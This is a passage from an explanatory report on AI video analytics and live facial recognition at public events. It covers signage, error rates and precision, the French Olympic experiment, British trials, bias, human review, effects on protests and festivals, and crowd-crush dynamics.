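The EDPB recommends a sign at eye level where people will see it before they enter the monitored area. The sign should give the purpose of the monitoring, the organisation responsible, people's rights and where to find a full information sheet, which should be available outside the monitored area or online. The CNIL also requires operators to tell people that software is analysing the images and what it does, because people can't tell this by looking at a camera. French law already requires the public to be informed about the experiment, but the experiment's evaluators found the public poorly informed.

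Long Beach has tried a more elaborate system, the Digital Rights Platform. By February 2025, Shaffer's team had put up 22 signs in three neighbourhoods, beside devices such as security cameras, plate readers and public Wi-Fi routers. Icons show what each device collects and why. A QR code leads to a page that explains who can see the data and how the city stores them, and residents can leave comments there.

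In March 2024, 77 residents tested the system in seven groups. Each group discussed privacy for 20 to 30 minutes, walked past the devices for about 45 minutes and then held a second discussion. During the walk, participants used an app to say what they thought each device collected, how comfortable they were with it, and whether the sign caught their attention. They left about 800 comments. Shaffer and an assistant sorted the comments and transcripts of the discussions by theme.

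Some participants said the platform increased their faith in local government, but others said they would not stop to read the signs or scan the QR codes in everyday life. The president of an organisation for older residents expected many people over 70 to walk past the codes without knowing what they were. A woman from a Latino rights organisation worried about people who do not speak English or who find technology difficult. Many participants wanted a way to opt out, which the signs did not offer. Shaffer concluded that the platform did not remove the imbalance of power between residents and the organisations collecting their data.

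The study cannot show how many passers-by notice a sign, because the participants were paid volunteers who had just spent up to half an hour discussing privacy. It does suggest a city should not put essential information behind a QR code, since even some of these volunteers would not scan one. Shaffer also warns that labelling every device could tire people out. California's warnings about nearly 900 harmful chemicals are so common that people can easily ignore them.

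A city could run a better test of a sign at a smaller event. Interviewers would stand beyond the sign and stop every tenth adult. They would first ask whether the person had noticed any signs, without mentioning cameras, and then ask what the cameras do, who runs them and whether anyone could look up a face afterwards. If 60 of 200 people had seen the sign and 40 of those understood it, only 20 per cent of the sample would have been properly informed, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. If most of the people who missed the sign came from one side road, the city should move the sign or add another there. If people read the sign but misunderstood it, the city should rewrite it. Interviewers need to speak the visitors' main languages, or the test will miss some of the people most likely to be confused.

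Signs reach only people who are already nearby. Amsterdam also has a public register, which Wray (2022) describes in *Cities urged to act on private sensors in public spaces*. Companies, research institutions and government bodies must report their sensors in public spaces, and an online map shows where the sensors are, what data they collect and how. Residents can check a street before going there, and journalists can see how many sensors an area has.

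The register exempts private doorbell cameras, as well as police cameras and other sensors used for investigation and public order, so it omits some of the equipment most likely to affect the people it films. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, called transparency "a step" and said the city still had to work out how residents could get their data from sensor owners. She also questioned whether video analysis was the right answer to crowding, since removing parking spaces would give people more room.

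### A sign for the festival

The counts-only version of the invented festival could use this sign:

> **Crowd-counting cameras ahead**
>
> Software checks how crowded this street is so that stewards can prevent a crush. It deletes each image immediately and does not record video or recognise faces. We cannot leave individual people out of the count, but you can avoid the cameras by taking Mill Lane. You can ask what data we hold and complain to the data protection authority. You can reach the City Events Department on 555 0100, and get full details by scanning the code or asking for a sheet at the information tent.

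The line about leaving people out assumes that a law or a valid local act has set aside the right to object. Without one, the sign would have to tell people how to object, and the city would have to be able to act on their objections. The promise to delete images must also be true during testing, unlike the one on Milan's street signs.

The signs should stand at every side road, before the first camera, and the information tent should be outside the cameras' view. Residents need the text of the signs by letter at least a week earlier.

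## Testing accuracy and counting the cost of errors

The sign for the invented festival says that software checks how crowded the street is so that stewards can prevent a crush. That is true only if the software detects a dangerous crowd and the stewards still trust its alerts after several hours. Vendors often cite a single accuracy figure as proof, but it is of little use to a city because dangerous events are rare. If one minute of footage in 10,000 shows a fire, software that never raises an alert is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

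### True alerts, false alerts and missed events

A system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | True alert | Missed event |
| No event | False alert | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the share of real events that trigger an alert. The false alert rate is the share of people or scenes that should not trigger an alert but do. It usually looks tiny, because it divides the errors by everybody who walked past. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It matters more to the officers who respond, because they see only the alerts.

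False alerts are fairly easy to count because someone reviews each one. Missed events are harder to count because the software doesn't log them. Laboratory testers can find them by running the software on footage in which they have already marked every event. To find them all in street footage, someone would have to watch everything the software watched, which is the work the city bought it to avoid. Checking a random sample of the footage takes less work, as does staging events to see whether the software reacts.

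### Five wanted people among 50,000 visitors

Suppose the police add face matching to the invented festival. Five of the 50,000 visitors are on their list, the software recognises 90 per cent of listed people, and its false alert rate is 0.1 per cent. For *N* visitors, *W* of them wanted, with a detection rate *d* and a false alert rate *f*:

precision = *Wd* / (*Wd* + (*N* − *W*)*f*)

On average, the software raises 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 correct alerts and 49,995 × 0.001, or about 50, false ones. Its precision is therefore 4.5 / 54.5, or about 8 per cent. Officers who acted on every alert would stop about eleven innocent visitors for each wanted one. Precision is this low because the festival has about 10,000 innocent visitors for every wanted one, so flagging even one in a thousand of them produces far more false alerts than correct ones.

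From August 2017 to July 2018, the German federal police tested three facial recognition systems at Berlin's Südkreuz station on about 300 volunteers. The volunteers carried transponders that logged when they passed, so the police could count the people the cameras missed. The interior ministry announced a detection rate above 80 per cent and a false alert rate below 0.1 per cent, which was respectable at the time. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, objected that the 80 per cent came from combining the three systems and that the best single system averaged 68.5 per cent. The club put the average false alert rate at 0.67 per cent, which would mean about 600 false alerts a day among the station's 90,000 passengers. A buyer should ask whether the detection rate and the false alert rate come from the same system at the same setting.

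Current systems raise far fewer false alerts. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that ended in October 2026 and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). That is a false alert rate of 0.00065 per cent. At the invented festival, this rate would produce a third of a false alert and raise precision to about 93 per cent.

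This is a large improvement, but the 93 per cent figure is still based on the assumptions that the software recognises 90 per cent of listed people and that five of them turn up. The Australian figures do not show how many listed people the software missed. Civil Liberties Australia also disputes how the police calculated the error rate. Dividing the nine errors by the number of alerts, for example, would give a much higher rate than dividing them by the number of faces scanned.

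If nobody on the watchlist passes the cameras, every alert is false, however accurate the software is. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that British Transport Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces at London stations and made no arrests. The six-month trial produced one alert, which was false, according to Slashdot's *500K Facial Recognition Scans at UK Stations Yield Zero Arrests* (2026). Precision was therefore zero, although the false alert rate was about 0.0002 per cent, even lower than in Australia.

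Bot Mutiny reports that Australian police scanned 223,749 faces at the Perth Royal Show, a large public event, and got 15 alerts, which led to three arrests and seven "interactions" with registered sex offenders. An alert can correctly identify a registered offender who has done nothing wrong that day. A city should therefore count how many alerts led to an outcome it wanted, as well as how many identified the right person.

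### A crowd that the software undercounts

For crowd safety, a missed event is more dangerous than a false alarm. Suppose one 100-square-metre stretch of the festival street has an alarm set to sound at 500 people, or five per square metre, the level at which the displays in Seoul turn red. If the stretch holds 550 people but the software undercounts by 15 per cent because people block one another from the camera's view, it reports about 468 and no alarm sounds. The alarm would not sound until the stretch held 589 people.

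The city could set the alarm at 425 to allow for the error. This works if the undercount stays at 15 per cent, but it probably grows as people press closer together. An average error measured on a half-empty street doesn't show how large the error will be on a packed one. A lower alarm level also causes more unnecessary alerts when the software counts correctly.

### What France learned from 800 cameras

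France tested software of this kind, without facial recognition, in the experiment that its 2023 Olympic law allowed. The results are in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation, a committee of members of parliament, academics, lawyers and representatives of the services that used the software. From April to December 2024, the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras.

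The interior ministry chose the software for every operator. A national laboratory tested five products on footage that the ministry had prepared, and three companies won contracts, but only two products were used. Wintics supplied the three operators in the Paris region, and Videtics supplied Cannes. The findings therefore mostly concern one company's software in 2024. Neither product learned from the footage it analysed on site.

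#### Calibration

Before each event, staff drew a detection zone on each camera's image and set the alarm levels. They used fixed cameras because the zone no longer matches the scene once a camera turns or zooms. SNCF at first spent nearly two weeks on this setup for events of one to three days. Cannes had only four days for it before its film festival because an interior ministry official had to be present throughout.

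Laboratory scores predicted few of the problems that arose in use, and much depended on how staff set up the cameras and detection zones. Because a camera image is flat, a man standing safely on a platform can appear to be on the track, and staff had to redraw zones to avoid such alerts. They had also calibrated cameras for the Olympics in fine weather, and when heavy rain came, operators had to switch some of them off for a while. The software performed worse in open spaces than in corridors, and it also did worse at night and with cameras mounted high up.

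#### Results

The operators counted their own alerts, with their own definitions of a correct one, so the comparison between them is rough.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Intrusion | 1,546 | 1,222 | 79% |
| RATP, Olympics | Density | 346 | 305 | 88% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 42 | 22% |
| SNCF, six events | Intrusion | 893 | 660 | 74% |
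| SNCF, six events | Abandoned objects | 629 | 206 | 33% |
| Police, Paralympics | Density | 401 | 359 | 90% |
| Police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The Comité d'évaluation rated the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusion, movement in the wrong direction and density. It considered the results for crowd movement uncertain because there were hardly any alerts. RATP had set the speed that triggers an alert so high that it received none during the Games.

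Detection of abandoned objects gave uneven results. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 abandoned-object alerts, of which 168 were false, mostly because of station furniture, puddles and reflections. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 concerned cleaning equipment, so only 21 were relevant. The software sometimes labelled people sitting still, notably homeless people, as objects. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival, people triggered alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, while the software missed some police officers' guns. With lower cameras and better settings, the software later detected soldiers' rifles at the Christmas market, but prams and bag straps still caused false alerts.

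The software was worst at detecting fires and fallen people. It flagged flashing lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise as fires, and in Cannes it once flagged the pavement as a person on the ground. The Paris police stopped trying to detect fallen people after the calibration stage.

The density figures matter most for the hypothetical festival, and they are less reassuring than 90 per cent sounds. Operators often set a high alarm threshold, such as more than ten people at over five per square metre, partly to spare staff from false alerts. This raises precision but makes the software more likely to miss a crowd. The software also had trouble counting tightly packed people, especially from the police's high-mounted cameras. SNCF reviewed crowding problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set up to measure density could have detected them.

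Nobody knows how many events the software missed in total. The committee asked several times for checks on samples of footage, but only some operators made them, and only occasionally. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue, the software detected two police patrols inside a restricted zone. The police checked whether any other patrols had passed only after the committee asked, and found none. RATP considered staging a crowd movement with its own staff in a closed station, but dropped the idea because it was unsure whether the law allowed it.

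#### What happened after the alerts

At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alerts in 13 days, or about two a minute around the clock. Usually one officer was on duty to check them. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, and none required anyone to go to the scene. RATP's software was far more precise, but staff passed only 14 of its 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics to the security control room.

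The Paris police made one intervention that they would not have made without the software, for an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. SNCF made seven, mostly for intrusions. RATP referred 62 cases to its control room over the whole experiment, and a few led to action. In Cannes, officers responded to one weapon alert and found a blunt katana won at a fairground stall.

These numbers are low partly because the Olympics had filled the streets with police, who saw most things for themselves. The software was more useful on a large uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne, where nobody stood guard but patrols could arrive quickly. The Comité d'évaluation also sees some value in alerts that only made an operator check a screen, and calls the operational benefit limited but real. The results are discouraging for a festival street full of stewards, because crowds usually become dense where staff are already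 present, and no density alert in the French experiment led to an intervention.

#### The public survey and the rights findings

The committee commissioned an online survey of 1,005 people in December 2024, along with three focus groups in Paris and Marseille. In the survey, 81 per cent favoured AI cameras that spot dangerous situations without recognising anyone, and 76 per cent favoured cameras that can recognise a particular person. But 62 per cent thought AI cameras would make general surveillance seem normal, 59 per cent feared misuse and 54 per cent feared discrimination. When asked for their main safety priority, 38 per cent chose more police on the streets and 18 per cent chose AI video. Only one in five said they knew exactly what the experiment was, so the support was mostly for the general idea.

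The Comité d'évaluation found that the experiment, as it stood, did not violate civil liberties in its design or its use. It found no use of the software beyond the authorised purposes and no discrimination in the choice of sites. The Paris police declined to use the software to find out what was damaging fibre-optic cables at night, because they doubted it was legal. Officers instead watched the recordings themselves and identified a stone marten as the cause.

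The committee found one procedural failure. The police signed the authorisation for the start of the Olympics on 25 July but published it five days later, which made it harder to challenge in court in time. The committee could not establish whether the cameras had deterred anyone from going anywhere. It also warned that the software could be turned against homeless people, given how often the software mistook them for luggage, and that people might get used to surveillance.

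The French Senate's law committee concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) counts 47 deployments at a total cost of about €0.9 million, and recommends extending the experiment with better training, clearer public information and a more independent evaluation. Its caution about an overall verdict is reasonable because the Olympics were so unusual. But the evidence on individual uses was clearer, and could have supported, for instance, dropping the detection of fires and fallen people at once while continuing to test intrusion detection. The senators wanted proof of effectiveness before any permanent scheme, but did not say what level of performance would count as proof or failure.

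### Facial recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after live facial recognition deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people in that year, eight of them Black. The force's annual report counts more than three million faces and 2,077 alerts, so over 99 per cent of the alerts were correct matches, but fewer than half led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest.

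More recently, the force mounted cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London, for six months. Over 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same period a year earlier. Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, this is weak evidence that the cameras caused the fall. The arrests are more convincing, and the contrast with the railway trial suggests that the watchlist and the location matter at least as much as the software.

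#### The threshold and the length of the list

Deployment figures cannot show how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed. The best British evidence on this is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police with volunteers who walked past the cameras. The software scores the similarity between faces from 0 to 1, and the police choose the score that triggers an alert.

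At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89 per cent of the listed volunteers. It raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. A longer list produces more false alerts because each extra entry is another chance of a coincidental resemblance. At the invented festival, with five wanted visitors, the longer list would produce about eight false alerts, and 35 per cent of all alerts would be correct. The shorter list would produce about one false alert, and 84 per cent would be correct. Police who add names "just in case" therefore increase the risk of a false alert for everyone who walks past.

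The threshold also affects how false alerts are distributed across ethnic groups. At 0.6 and above, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups. At lower settings, Black people set off significantly more false alerts. The Metropolitan Police has since used 0.64, a setting at which the test produced no false alerts. But a test with few or no errors can't show that errors fall equally on all groups. Pete Fussey, who studied the force's early trials, has criticised it for claiming too much from such small numbers.

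It is similarly hard to tell from the ten false alerts in London whether the software is biased, because that depends partly on who was scanned. Over half of the city's deployments were in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the London average, according to research by a Green Party member of the London Assembly. If 40 per cent of the people scanned were Black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on Black people by chance about one time in 80. If 60 per cent were Black, it would happen about one time in six. The list also matters, because false matches usually pair people who look similar. A list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software is equally accurate for every group. Raising the threshold would not correct an unbalanced list.

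Differences between groups can be much larger in searches of stored photographs. In December 2025, the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of the software that police use to search the Police National Database. At a low threshold, searches produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people, 5.5 per cent of Black people and 9.9 per cent of Black women. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but lowered it again after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Changing the threshold can therefore make a good test result out of date within days, even if the software stays the same.

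### What human review can correct

When concerns are raised about errors, police and vendors often point out that a person checks every alert. This helps with false alerts when the check is easy. An operator who gets an intrusion alert and sees a branch moving in the wind can dismiss the alert in seconds. RATP's staff checked doubtful alerts in pairs and looked at neighbouring cameras for another angle. The French software did not mark what had triggered an alert, so operators had to search the picture for it. RATP would have liked a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the image for themselves.

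Faces are harder to check because the software has already picked out somebody who looks like the person on the list. People are also worse at comparing strangers' faces than they tend to think. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White et al., 2014) found that trained officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

The *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers 42 matches that officers checked on screen. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but four disappeared into the crowd. Although the on-screen check had removed many errors, 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person.

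Today's software makes fewer mistakes, but officers still don't catch all of them before approaching somebody. The BBC reports that four of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were not stopped. According to Bot Mutiny, all nine incorrect alerts in Western Australia led to an interaction with the person flagged, though none led to an arrest. In these cases, innocent people had to go through a conversation in the street before the mistake was corrected. Such conversations can also go badly. Shaun Thompson, a claimant in the High Court case about London's policy, says that officers kept demanding his fingerprints after he had shown them identity documents.

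Reviewing alerts does not catch events the system misses, since those produce no alert. It may even make misses more likely if staff stop watching the other screens. The French human rights league LDH warned the Comité d'évaluation that operators might follow the machine's prompts instead of looking for danger themselves. A reviewer also cannot fix a badly chosen list or keep up with two alerts a minute for a whole shift.

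### What to require before launch

A city should test the system in the street where it will run, with the cameras at their final height and the software version it will use. At the invented festival, the crowd supervisor wants a warning at four people per square metre, so staff could mark out 20 square metres and ask 80 volunteers to stand inside. They should repeat this with 60 and 100 volunteers, in bright sun, at dusk and with umbrellas up. If the software catches all of 30 dangerous crowds, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Getting that limit below 5 per cent takes about 60 such crowds without a miss. The city should also run the system at a smaller event to count false alerts, because the staged tests won't include the odd shadows and pushchairs of a real street.

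If the police want to use face matching, they need to run a similar test in which they put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the cameras, as in Berlin. The volunteers should include enough people of each ethnic group, sex and age group to reveal any meaningful difference in error rates. A laboratory test can replace part of this if it used the same software version, threshold and watchlist length.

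The city should then publish the results with the alarm density, similarity threshold and maximum list length used in the test. Knowing that the threshold is 0.64 does not help anyone hide their face, although police may worry that publishing these settings helps criminals. Any later change to the settings should require a new test, since the old results would no longer apply.

Finally, the city should write down the level of failure at which it will switch the system off before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it can always blame poor results on bad weather, a short trial or an unusual event, and continue. The right level depends on how much staff can handle. If the supervisor needs two minutes to check an alert, ten false alerts an hour take up a third of her time. The events department could decide not to launch if the software misses more than one of 60 staged crowds. During the event,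 it could switch the software off after ten false alerts in an hour, or as soon as a steward reports a dangerous crowd in a zone that shows green. For face matching, the limit could be two wrongful stops. The stewards' crowd plan has to work without the software, so that the supervisor can switch it off at any moment without putting visitors at risk.

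## Festivals, marches and other gatherings

A city can count and limit wrongful stops, but correct identifications also do harm at many gatherings, because attendance reveals something about a person. Attending a Pride march suggests that someone is gay or has gay friends, attending Friday prayers suggests their religion, and attending a demonstration suggests a political opinion. The same camera would reveal much less on an ordinary shopping street. European law gives special protection to information about sexual orientation, religion and political opinions.

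Gatherings bring thousands of people past a few cameras in one afternoon, so a single recording can amount to a list of a movement's supporters. People who stay away from a march because of the cameras make it smaller and leave the remaining marchers more exposed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a Brooklyn imam whose congregants told him they would pray at home because of the police camera outside the mosque.

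### Whether cameras keep people away

A good test of this chilling effect would compare turnout at similar protests with and without face matching, but such tests seem to be scarce. In *Surveillance experiences of extinction rebellion activists and police*, a study of Dutch climate protests, Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) note that little research exists on how surveillance affects activists or police.

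Most of the figures on protest attendance come from asking people what they would do. UnHerd (2026), summarising earlier British surveys, reports that about a third of people said they would be unlikely to attend a protest or picket line where police were using live facial recognition. More people still supported its use at peaceful protests than opposed it. The one-third figure probably overstates how many people the technology deters, since some of them would not have gone anyway. A better survey would describe a march with live facial recognition to half its respondents and the same march without it to the other half, then compare how many in each half say they would attend.

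Experiments have measured how surveillance affects behaviour, but not attendance. Karpa (2025) surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, randomly assigning them to read a reminder of government surveillance, an assurance of privacy, or neither. The reminder cut responses to sensitive questions by about three percentage points, while the assurance had no effect, which suggests that a city's reassuring signs may not calm people. Festic, Buchi and colleagues also found self-censorship in an online experiment that followed a representative sample over time, with no evidence that it was stronger in one social group than another. The effect on attendance could be larger, because marching is riskier than answering a question, or smaller in a country where people trust the police.

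The evidence about real protests comes mainly from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest, and found that more purchases led to less unrest afterwards. Fear may not be the only reason, because police can also use the software to find organisers and detain them before anybody gathers. China also punishes protest much more harshly than most democracies, so the size of the effect would not carry over to protests in Europe.

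Interviews can show how fear of surveillance works, but not how common it is. A UN study from April 2026, by the special rapporteur Gina Romero with Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, drew on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. All of them had been targets of digital surveillance, so they are not typical festival visitors. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, people often changed how they took part instead of withdrawing, for example by using encrypted messages or softer language, and attendance counts would not detect these changes.

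A head count can also fail to show that people stayed at home. If attendance at the hypothetical festival normally varies by 10 per cent with the weather, nobody would notice the loss of 1,500 of its 50,000 visitors, even if they included most of the migrants who had planned to come. To find out who stayed away and why, a city should ask community groups as well as look at the total.

### What assembly law requires

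The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, explained the right of peaceful assembly in its General Comment 37 (2020). The Committee said that people keep their right to privacy when they gather in public, and that facial recognition can violate it. Authorities may use surveillance to detect threats of violence but never to intimidate participants, and they need published rules for collecting, sharing and keeping the data. They should let people take part anonymously, including with their faces covered, unless a person's conduct gives grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason.

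The right covers much more than political rallies. A gathering that expresses a view or affirms a group's identity is protected even if it is also entertainment, a religious event or a market. A purely commercial fair is normally not protected, but a carnival that celebrates a community's heritage has a good claim to protection.

General comments carry authority but do not bind courts directly, whereas a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights binds the state concerned. The court's leading case on facial recognition is *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram. A week later they arrested him in the metro, and a Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating without notifying the authorities.

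Russia never admitted to using facial recognition, but the judges inferred that police had used it to identify him from the pictures and had then used live facial recognition to find him. They held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. He had protested peacefully and his offence was minor, so they saw no pressing social need for such an intrusive method. The judgment leaves room for face matching against serious crime, but very little for using it to fine peaceful demonstrators.

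American law protects membership lists better than it protects people who gather in public. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its members' names. A camera system that records who attends each meeting could produce much the same list without the organisation's cooperation. But Valeska (2021) explains in *First Amendment Limitations On Public Disclosure Of Protest Surveillance* that the court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that a "subjective chill" did not entitle people to challenge an army programme that monitored political activity. Protesters who can show only that they fear the cameras may therefore never get a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

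### Boston's unannounced test

The city of Boston tested IBM software on the audience of Boston Calling, a music festival on the plaza outside City Hall, on 25 and 26 May 2013 and again that September, without telling the audience. The newspaper investigation that uncovered the test, quoted in Techdirt's *Boston Police Used Facial Recognition Software To Grab Photos Of Every Person* (2014), found that the software analysed each passer-by's height, clothing and skin colour. IAPP's *About those facial recognition experiments at your nearest music festival* reports at least 10 cameras and describes plans to use "Face Capture" on "every person". One document defined a person of interest as "anyone who walks through the door".

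The newspaper conceded that few people at the festival expected much privacy, because photographers and people taking selfies were everywhere. But festivalgoers' photos do not sort people by skin colour for the city government. WBUR's *Boston Tested Surveillance Software* (2014) reports that the city denied tracking anyone by race or other characteristics, and puts the cost of the test at $650,000. A spokeswoman added that the city might run similar tests in future, again without telling people.

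The mayor's office listed many purposes for the software, including permits, basic services, traffic, public safety and engagement through social media, according to WBUR's *'Event Monitoring' Software At Boston Calling Raises Big Surveillance Questions* (2014). No single decision depended on the output. The city did not use the software at the 2014 concerts, partly because officials could not find a good public-safety need for it, and never produced a privacy policy for the pictures, according to adamg's *Smile for the cameras, kids* (2014). Pollstar's *Boston Calling's Surveillance Test* reports that the promoters had not known about the test either. They run the entrances and manage the stewards, so they could have told the city what they needed before it spent the money.

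### Budapest Pride

Hungary openly threatened to identify people who took part in banned gatherings. In March 2025, its parliament passed a law that let police ban gatherings for breaching a 2021 law against showing children LGBT-related content. Taking part in a banned gathering became a petty offence with a fine of up to €500. Police had been able to use face matching in criminal cases since 2015, and for petty offences that carry a prison sentence since 2024. The 2025 changes extended its use to every petty offence, including those that carry only a fine.

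Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Police open a petty-offence case, which they can do during the march and without a judge.
2. They send images of faces from security cameras, their own recordings or any other source to a system that the energy ministry runs.
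3. The system compares each face with those in a national register.
4. It returns the five closest matches, and police may choose a suspect from them.

At most one of the five can be the marcher, and none will be if the marcher is not in the register. The authorities refused to disclose the software's accuracy, and police bodies said they kept no figures on wrongful identifications. Covering one's face at any protest was a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, although General Comment 37 protects protesters' anonymity. ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) argues that the system also breached the European ban on live identification by police.

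Police banned Budapest Pride on 19 June 2025. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, held it anyway on 28 June as a city council event. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) puts the crowd at about 300,000, and a news agency estimated more than 200,000. The authorities announced they would not bring petty-offence cases against participants. But prosecutors later charged the mayor and the organiser of a banned march of about 10,000 people in Pécs. Courts suspended both cases in March 2026 and referred the law to Hungary's Constitutional Court.

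ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* calls the turnout at Budapest Pride a record. The ban had also turned Pride into a protest against the government, which gave many people a new reason to go, so the high turnout could hide the absence of people frightened off by facial recognition. For example, a teacher who had not come out to her employer could have stayed at home while ten supporters with less to lose attended. The three organisations also report that organisers avoided topics that might trigger a ban, cancelled events or looked for a friendly mayor to host them.

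Viktor Orbán, whose government wrote the law, lost the April 2026 election. Police allowed that year's Pride, although, as Czene (2026) points out in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, the legal power to ban it was still in force on the day. Ellerton (2026) reports in *Budapest Pride* that at least 100,000 people marched in 40-degree heat. The crowd was well below the previous year's even though the threat had faded, so the difference between the two totals is poor evidence about fear of the cameras.

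*Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October 2026 to remove the passages against "promoting" homosexuality from the child protection law. The power to ban gatherings relied on those passages, so it should now have little effect. However, another statute allows face matching for petty offences, so removing the passages does not by itself end it.

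### Notting Hill Carnival

London's Notting Hill Carnival celebrates Caribbean culture and draws more than a million people over a weekend. In August 2025, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition cameras on the approaches and exits, but not inside the event. The watchlist covered people wanted by police, missing people and people under court orders to prevent sexual harm (Jacques, 2025, *MPS to use live facial recognition cameras at Notting Hill Carnival*). The force wanted to "identify and intercept" people who posed a risk to the public (BBC, *Facial recognition tech for Notting Hill Carnival*).

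Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that the force had already dropped the technology at Carnival once, after an outcry over bias, and that police were writing their own rules without legislation. Whether the complaint about bias holds depends on the threshold and the watchlist, but the complaint about legislation would apply even if the software made no errors. Cameras at the boundary still film most Carnival-goers, who have to cross it to get in, unless some entrances have no cameras.

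The force used the cameras again in 2026, when facial recognition contributed to 121 of 636 arrests, or 19 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Notting Hill Carnival Sees 636 Arrests* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *UK police deploy facial recognition at London's Notting Hill Carnival* puts the 2025 figure at 52 of 423 arrests. The 423 was probably an early count, because IBTimes UK describes 636 as a 20 per cent rise, which implies about 530 arrests the year before.

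Serious incidents fell in 2026, but as with the fall in crime in Croydon, no comparison shows whether the cameras were the reason. The arrests show that the software found wanted people, but somebody wanted for an old burglary is not necessarily a danger to Carnival. If police list everyone they would like to find, they are using a cultural event as a convenient place to look. A list limited to people who threaten the crowd would be shorter and easier to justify to those attending.

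On 16 May 2026, police used live facial recognition at a London protest for the first time, during an anti-immigration demonstration, according to a Big Brother Watch (2026) post about a Reuters report. People who welcomed the cameras there should consider whether they would accept them at their own marches.

### Seeing a dangerous crowd and acting on it

None of these cases counts against measuring crowd density, and there are serious reasons to do it. People in a crush usually die because they cannot expand their chests to breathe. Those at the back keep walking because they cannot see what is happening in front. An overhead view can show the danger to someone able to stop them.

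Video analysis has helped to explain how crushes develop. In January 2006, more than 340 pilgrims died near Mecca during the Hajj. Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen (2007), in *Dynamics of crowd disasters*, analysed recordings of the crowd and found two sudden changes. Smooth walking gave way to waves of stopping and starting, and then to "turbulence", in which the crowd pushed people in all directions and some fell. Density alone did not mark the final stage well, so they multiplied it by how much people's velocities varied:

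*P* = *ρ* × Var(*v*)

Here *ρ* is the number of people per square metre and Var(*v*) is the local variance of their velocities. Turbulence began when the crowd pressure reached about 0.02 per second squared. With six people per square metre and a variance of 0.002, the pressure is 0.012, below the threshold. If the variance doubles to 0.004, still a difference of only a few centimetres a second between neighbours, the pressure rises to 0.024, but a display that shows only density would not change. The threshold comes from a single disaster, so a city should not use it to set an automatic alarm, but a supervisor should treat jerky movement in a dense crowd as an emergency.

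The Saudi authorities reorganised the routes and timetables, and the next Hajj passed safely. These changes did not require identifying individual pilgrims. But in 2015 another crush on the pilgrimage killed more than 2,000 people, by the Associated Press's count, so applying what was learned at one site had not made the whole pilgrimage safe.

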